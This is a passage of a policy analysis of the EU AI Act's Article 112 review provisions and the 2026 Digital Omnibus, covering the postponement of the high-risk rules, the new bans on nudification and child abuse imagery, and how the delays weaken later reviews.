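Under Article 112(1), the yearly assessments run from the Act's entry into force, and the Commission accepted in its report that monitoring and revision begin before the other rules apply. The argument that the report was early is a technical one. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and Article 112 is not among the exceptions, so on this reading the Commission had no duty to review anything before then.

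The lack of a deadline for submitting the findings is a better defence, but it excuses only a late report, not a late assessment. The Commission collected most of its evidence within the first year. However, the report discusses a policy paper from November 2025, so the Commission was still working on the assessment months later. It therefore fell behind the yearly schedule, although Article 112 sets no penalty for that.

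### The second review and the classification guidelines

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a report on the second assessment, which is due this year. Some preparation may be under way. Uuk reported that Member States shared their experience with the banned practices at the AI Board meeting on 18 November. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and other stakeholders, had discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice.

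The guidelines on high-risk classification are also unfinished, as far as the public record shows. The Commission left several questions from the review to them, including some kinds of personalised learning and whether political deepfakes can count as systems for influencing elections. The original deadline was February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission released a draft on 19 May, one day before the review report, and took comments until 23 June (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) provided for consulting the AI Board again before adoption. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidelines as a draft after the Omnibus had changed the dates.

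The guidelines are less urgent for companies now that the high-risk rules have been postponed, but the Commission still needs them for the annual review. It cannot easily tell which systems are missing from the list without a settled view of what the existing use cases cover.

Evidence from enforcement will also be limited. Authorities gained the power to enforce the original eight bans on 2 August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the Future of Privacy Forum updated after the Omnibus, noted that several Member States had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems. If the Commission completes its second assessment by the end of 2026, it will have at most five months of enforcement of those bans to examine, and no enforcement of the high-risk rules.

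## The Digital Omnibus: did it use the review provisions or go around them?

When the Commission concluded in May 2026 that it was too early to change Annex III, Parliament and the Council had already agreed to postpone the high-risk rules and rewrite other parts of the Act. The Omnibus broke no rule in Article 112, but the legislators settled its content before the Commission had published any report under that article. That order is easier to defend for the new dates than for the substantive changes.

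### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital law. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The two institutions then negotiated in a trilogue, a closed meeting with the Commission. They failed to agree in April (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and reached a deal on 7 May.

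Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the negotiators' hard deadline of 2 August, when the high-risk rules for Annex III would otherwise have started to apply.

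The rules for Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

### The readiness trigger

The European Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable, under which the high-risk rules would have started after it adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The Annex III rules would have applied six months after that decision and the Annex I rules twelve months after. If the Commission had adopted the decision on 1 December 2026, for example, the rules would have applied from 1 June 2027 and 1 December 2027 respectively. Without a decision, they would still have applied from the backstop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

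Parliament and the Council removed the trigger from the Commission's proposal and turned its backstop dates into fixed dates. *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) records that both had proposed fixed dates before the trilogue. Companies can now plan around known dates, but these are the latest the Commission's version would have allowed.

The trigger would also have given the Commission some control over when the rules started, which it did not have under the Act. The proposed decision was not a delegated act, so Parliament and the Council would have had no period to object. The Commission could also have declared the support adequate without a full set of harmonised standards, because it could count its own guidelines and "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself.

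The legislators also limited the Commission's discretion over enforcement. The Commission wanted to define the AI Office's new enforcement powers in an implementing act. The final law sets out most of those powers itself, in Articles 75a to 75d, and uses implementing acts for procedural matters such as limitation periods and access to files.

### Other changes that matter for later reviews

A provider that decides its Annex III system is exempt from high-risk status must register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it and shortened the registration form. Providers must still state which exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. The Commission can therefore count how often providers use each exemption, but it cannot judge whether they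 use it properly without the fuller assessments that national authorities can request.

Once machinery moves to Section B of Annex I, Article 112 will still apply to AI in machinery, but the Machinery Regulation will contain the detailed requirements, including those on reporting serious incidents. The Commission will therefore have to combine what it learns under both laws.

The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. A system that only improves convenience or performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Neither this change nor the move of machinery was in the Commission's proposal.

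### The case for acting early

The Commission mainly argued that companies could not reasonably comply on time. It cited the lack of standards and guidance, and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that certify products. It warned that these problems would raise costs and slow innovation. Parliament and the Council accepted this reasoning in the recitals, writing that keeping the original date was not justified given the risk of higher costs.

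Events have supported the factual part of this argument. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, but the first came out in October 2026, two months after the original start date. Without the Omnibus, a company selling CV-sorting software would have had to meet requirements on data quality and human oversight before any harmonised standard existed for showing that it had done so.

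But companies can comply without harmonised standards. The Commission was itself responsible for some of the missing support, including common specifications and guidelines. And a shortage of certification bodies matters little for most of Annex III, because providers of those systems will usually check their own compliance. The readiness argument is therefore stronger for products under Annex I, although Annex III received the longer postponement.

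Supporters can also point to the procedure. The Commission noted that a law adopted by the ordinary legislative procedure has to be amended in the same way, and the Omnibus followed that procedure. The elected Parliament approved the result by a large majority.

### The case against

The main EU data protection bodies gave the proposal qualified support. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their joint opinion of 20 January 2026 backed the aim of solving practical problems but said that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) notes that they were especially concerned about privacy and data protection.

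Their specific requests, as Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* lists them, included:

- keeping the registration duty for systems that providers consider exempt;
- keeping companies responsible for their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI competently;
- allowing the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias only where strictly necessary.

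The final law is closer to these requests than the proposal was. It keeps the registration requirement and allows the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary, while the Commission had proposed allowing it where necessary. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission had wanted to replace that duty with encouragement from itself and the Member States.

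A broader objection is that the Act was a political bargain, and reopening one part encourages demands to reopen the rest. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned before the trilogue that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. To some extent this happened, as a proposal that the Commission described as technical became a law that also changed which products the high-risk rules cover directly and which practices the Act bans.

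*Digital Omnibus on AI: the trilogue deal is done* (2026), a briefing on the agreement, points out that several provisions were in no institution's position before the trilogue. One appears to be the power to relieve manufacturers of duties that overlap with product law. The recital explaining that power is only in the draft agreement column of the 8 May negotiating table, which sets the three institutions' texts side by side. Outsiders had little chance to comment on the power before the deal.

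### Whether evaluation had to come first

Article 112 does not make a report a condition for amending the Act or stop the Commission from proposing amendments between reviews. It also could not bind Parliament and the Council, because they can always amend an ordinary law with a later one. The Commission's Better Regulation guidelines call for evaluating a law before revising it, but they are internal policy.

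The Commission cannot move the dates by delegated act, so the choice was between passing a new law and letting the rules start on time.

The Commission could not realistically have done a full evaluation before the postponement. Nobody can measure the effects of rules that do not apply yet, and the first broad reports were due two years after the original start date. The Commission could, however, find out in 2025 whether companies and authorities were ready, and its consultations addressed this.

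This defence does not work for the AI literacy duty, which had applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission could have done at least a preliminary evaluation of the duty. The recitals refer instead to experience shared by stakeholders and to data showing an extra burden on smaller companies.

The product changes are harder to judge. Legislators didn't need years of experience to spot an overlap, because they could see from the texts that two laws both require a manufacturer to manage risks. But the texts are weaker evidence of whether the product law protects people equally well in practice. Parliament and the Council made lasting changes to the scope of the Annex I rules, when they could have postponed the rules and left their scope alone until manufacturers had some experience of complying.

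### Whether the evidence was good enough

The Commission published a staff working document with the proposal in place of a full impact assessment. The Commission argued that the amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That argument is hard to accept for the dates, because the Commission could have compared a trigger with fixed dates, a short delay with a long one, or a general delay with one limited to the duties that most needed standards. Parliament and the Council later chose a different option from the one the Commission had proposed.

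The consultations were large but not closely focused on the Act. Three in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses in total, but they mainly covered AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy. A later call for evidence on the whole simplification package drew 513 responses, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate survey. The Commission published its proposal five weeks after the call for evidence closed. In the section of its explanatory memorandum on evaluations of existing law, it cited the staff working document but no completed evaluation of the Act.

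The Commission estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million, but its memorandum does not estimate the harm that delaying protection might cause. The Commission argues that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. But the people those requirements protect would have to wait longer for them. If a new CV-sorting system treats applicants unfairly in early 2027, its maker will not yet have had to meet the Act's requirements on bias, which would already have applied under the original dates.

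The argument is weaker still because Parliament and the Council added provisions in 2026 that a staff working document from November 2025 could not have assessed. The claim that the same systems would face the same requirements was also no longer true of the final law. The evidence showed that many companies and authorities were not ready, but it gave much weaker support for choosing a sixteen-month delay, and even less for changing the scope of the rules.

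### The new bans

The new bans have the clearest link to Article 112. In recital 10, the European Parliament and the Council point out that Article 112(1) keeps the banned practices under review. They then justify the amendment by the widespread use of AI to make child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent, but cite no finding from the review.

The initiative to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, came from the legislators, since the Commission's proposal did not amend Article 5. Parliament's announcement of the deal describes the ban as a key part of Parliament's mandate. In the recitals, the legislators describe an "urgent need" created by the spread of these apps.

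The law contains two prohibitions, which the Commission's overview of the Act counts as one. The first covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to providers in two situations:

- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
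- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

A nudification app is therefore illegal because of its purpose. A general image generator is legal if its provider takes adequate steps to prevent nudification and correct misuse. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited material.

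Negotiators reached the deal thirteen days before the Commission's review report came out, so the published report cannot have influenced them, although the Commission's earlier letter to Lagodinsky may have. Parliament had the report for almost four weeks before its final vote. Acting before the report did little harm, because the Commission reached the same conclusion about the gap. Waiting for it before starting work on a ban would have delayed protection for no clear benefit.

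### What later reviews will lose

The Omnibus did not change the review dates, so the high-risk rules will have applied for less time when the main reports are due. The table shows the difference in months.

| Report due | Annex III: original dates | Annex III: now | Annex I: original dates | Annex I: now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 August 2029 | 36 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
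| 2 August 2031 | 60 | 44 | 48 | 36 |

The usable evidence will cover less time than this, because the Commission needs time to collect and analyse it. The incident data in the first annual review ended about a year before the report came out. With the same gap, the data for the August 2028 reports would end in August 2027, four months before any high-risk rules apply.

The exemption for systems already on the market will reduce the evidence further, because the postponement moved its cut-off too. Under the original dates, a company that launched a CV-sorting product in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it can keep selling the same model after December 2027 without complying, unless it changes the design significantly. One unit lawfully sold before the cut-off exempts the whole model. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in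 any case, but that is after both the 2028 and 2029 reports.

In one respect, the loss is smaller than the table suggests. If the rules had started in August 2026, few authorities would have been ready to enforce them and companies would have had no harmonised standards to follow, so the first year might have produced more evidence about confusion than about whether the rules protect people. That evidence would still have been useful for judging how well the national authorities were working, which is one of the subjects of the 2028 reports.

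Other parts of the 2028 reviews should be almost unaffected. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, so the Commission will have up to two years of experience with them. Generative AI systems already on the market by that August date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

The problem is worse for the review of the Annex III area headings. After 2028 it is not due again until 2032, so the first scheduled review with substantial evidence from the high-risk rules could come almost five years after those rules start. The Commission could fill the gap by covering the headings in its general report of 2029. Parliament and the Council could have avoided the problem by postponing the first review by about a year. They amended Articles 111 and 113 to adjust the timetable but left Article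 112 unchanged. The Commission also relied on these reviews when it proposed the Omnibus, since its monitoring plans referred to the regular evaluation of the Act.

### Whether the dates could move again

In recital 40, Parliament and the Council wrote that the Commission should have the support measures ready in time, partly "to avoid further delays". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. If most of the standards were still missing in 2027, the Commission could make the same case for postponement that it made in 2025.

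A second postponement would need another law, because the legislators rejected the trigger. If that law took as long as the Omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by about the start of April 2027 to change the December date in time. Parliament and the Council would again have to decide without the main reports under Article 112, the first of which are not due until August 2028.
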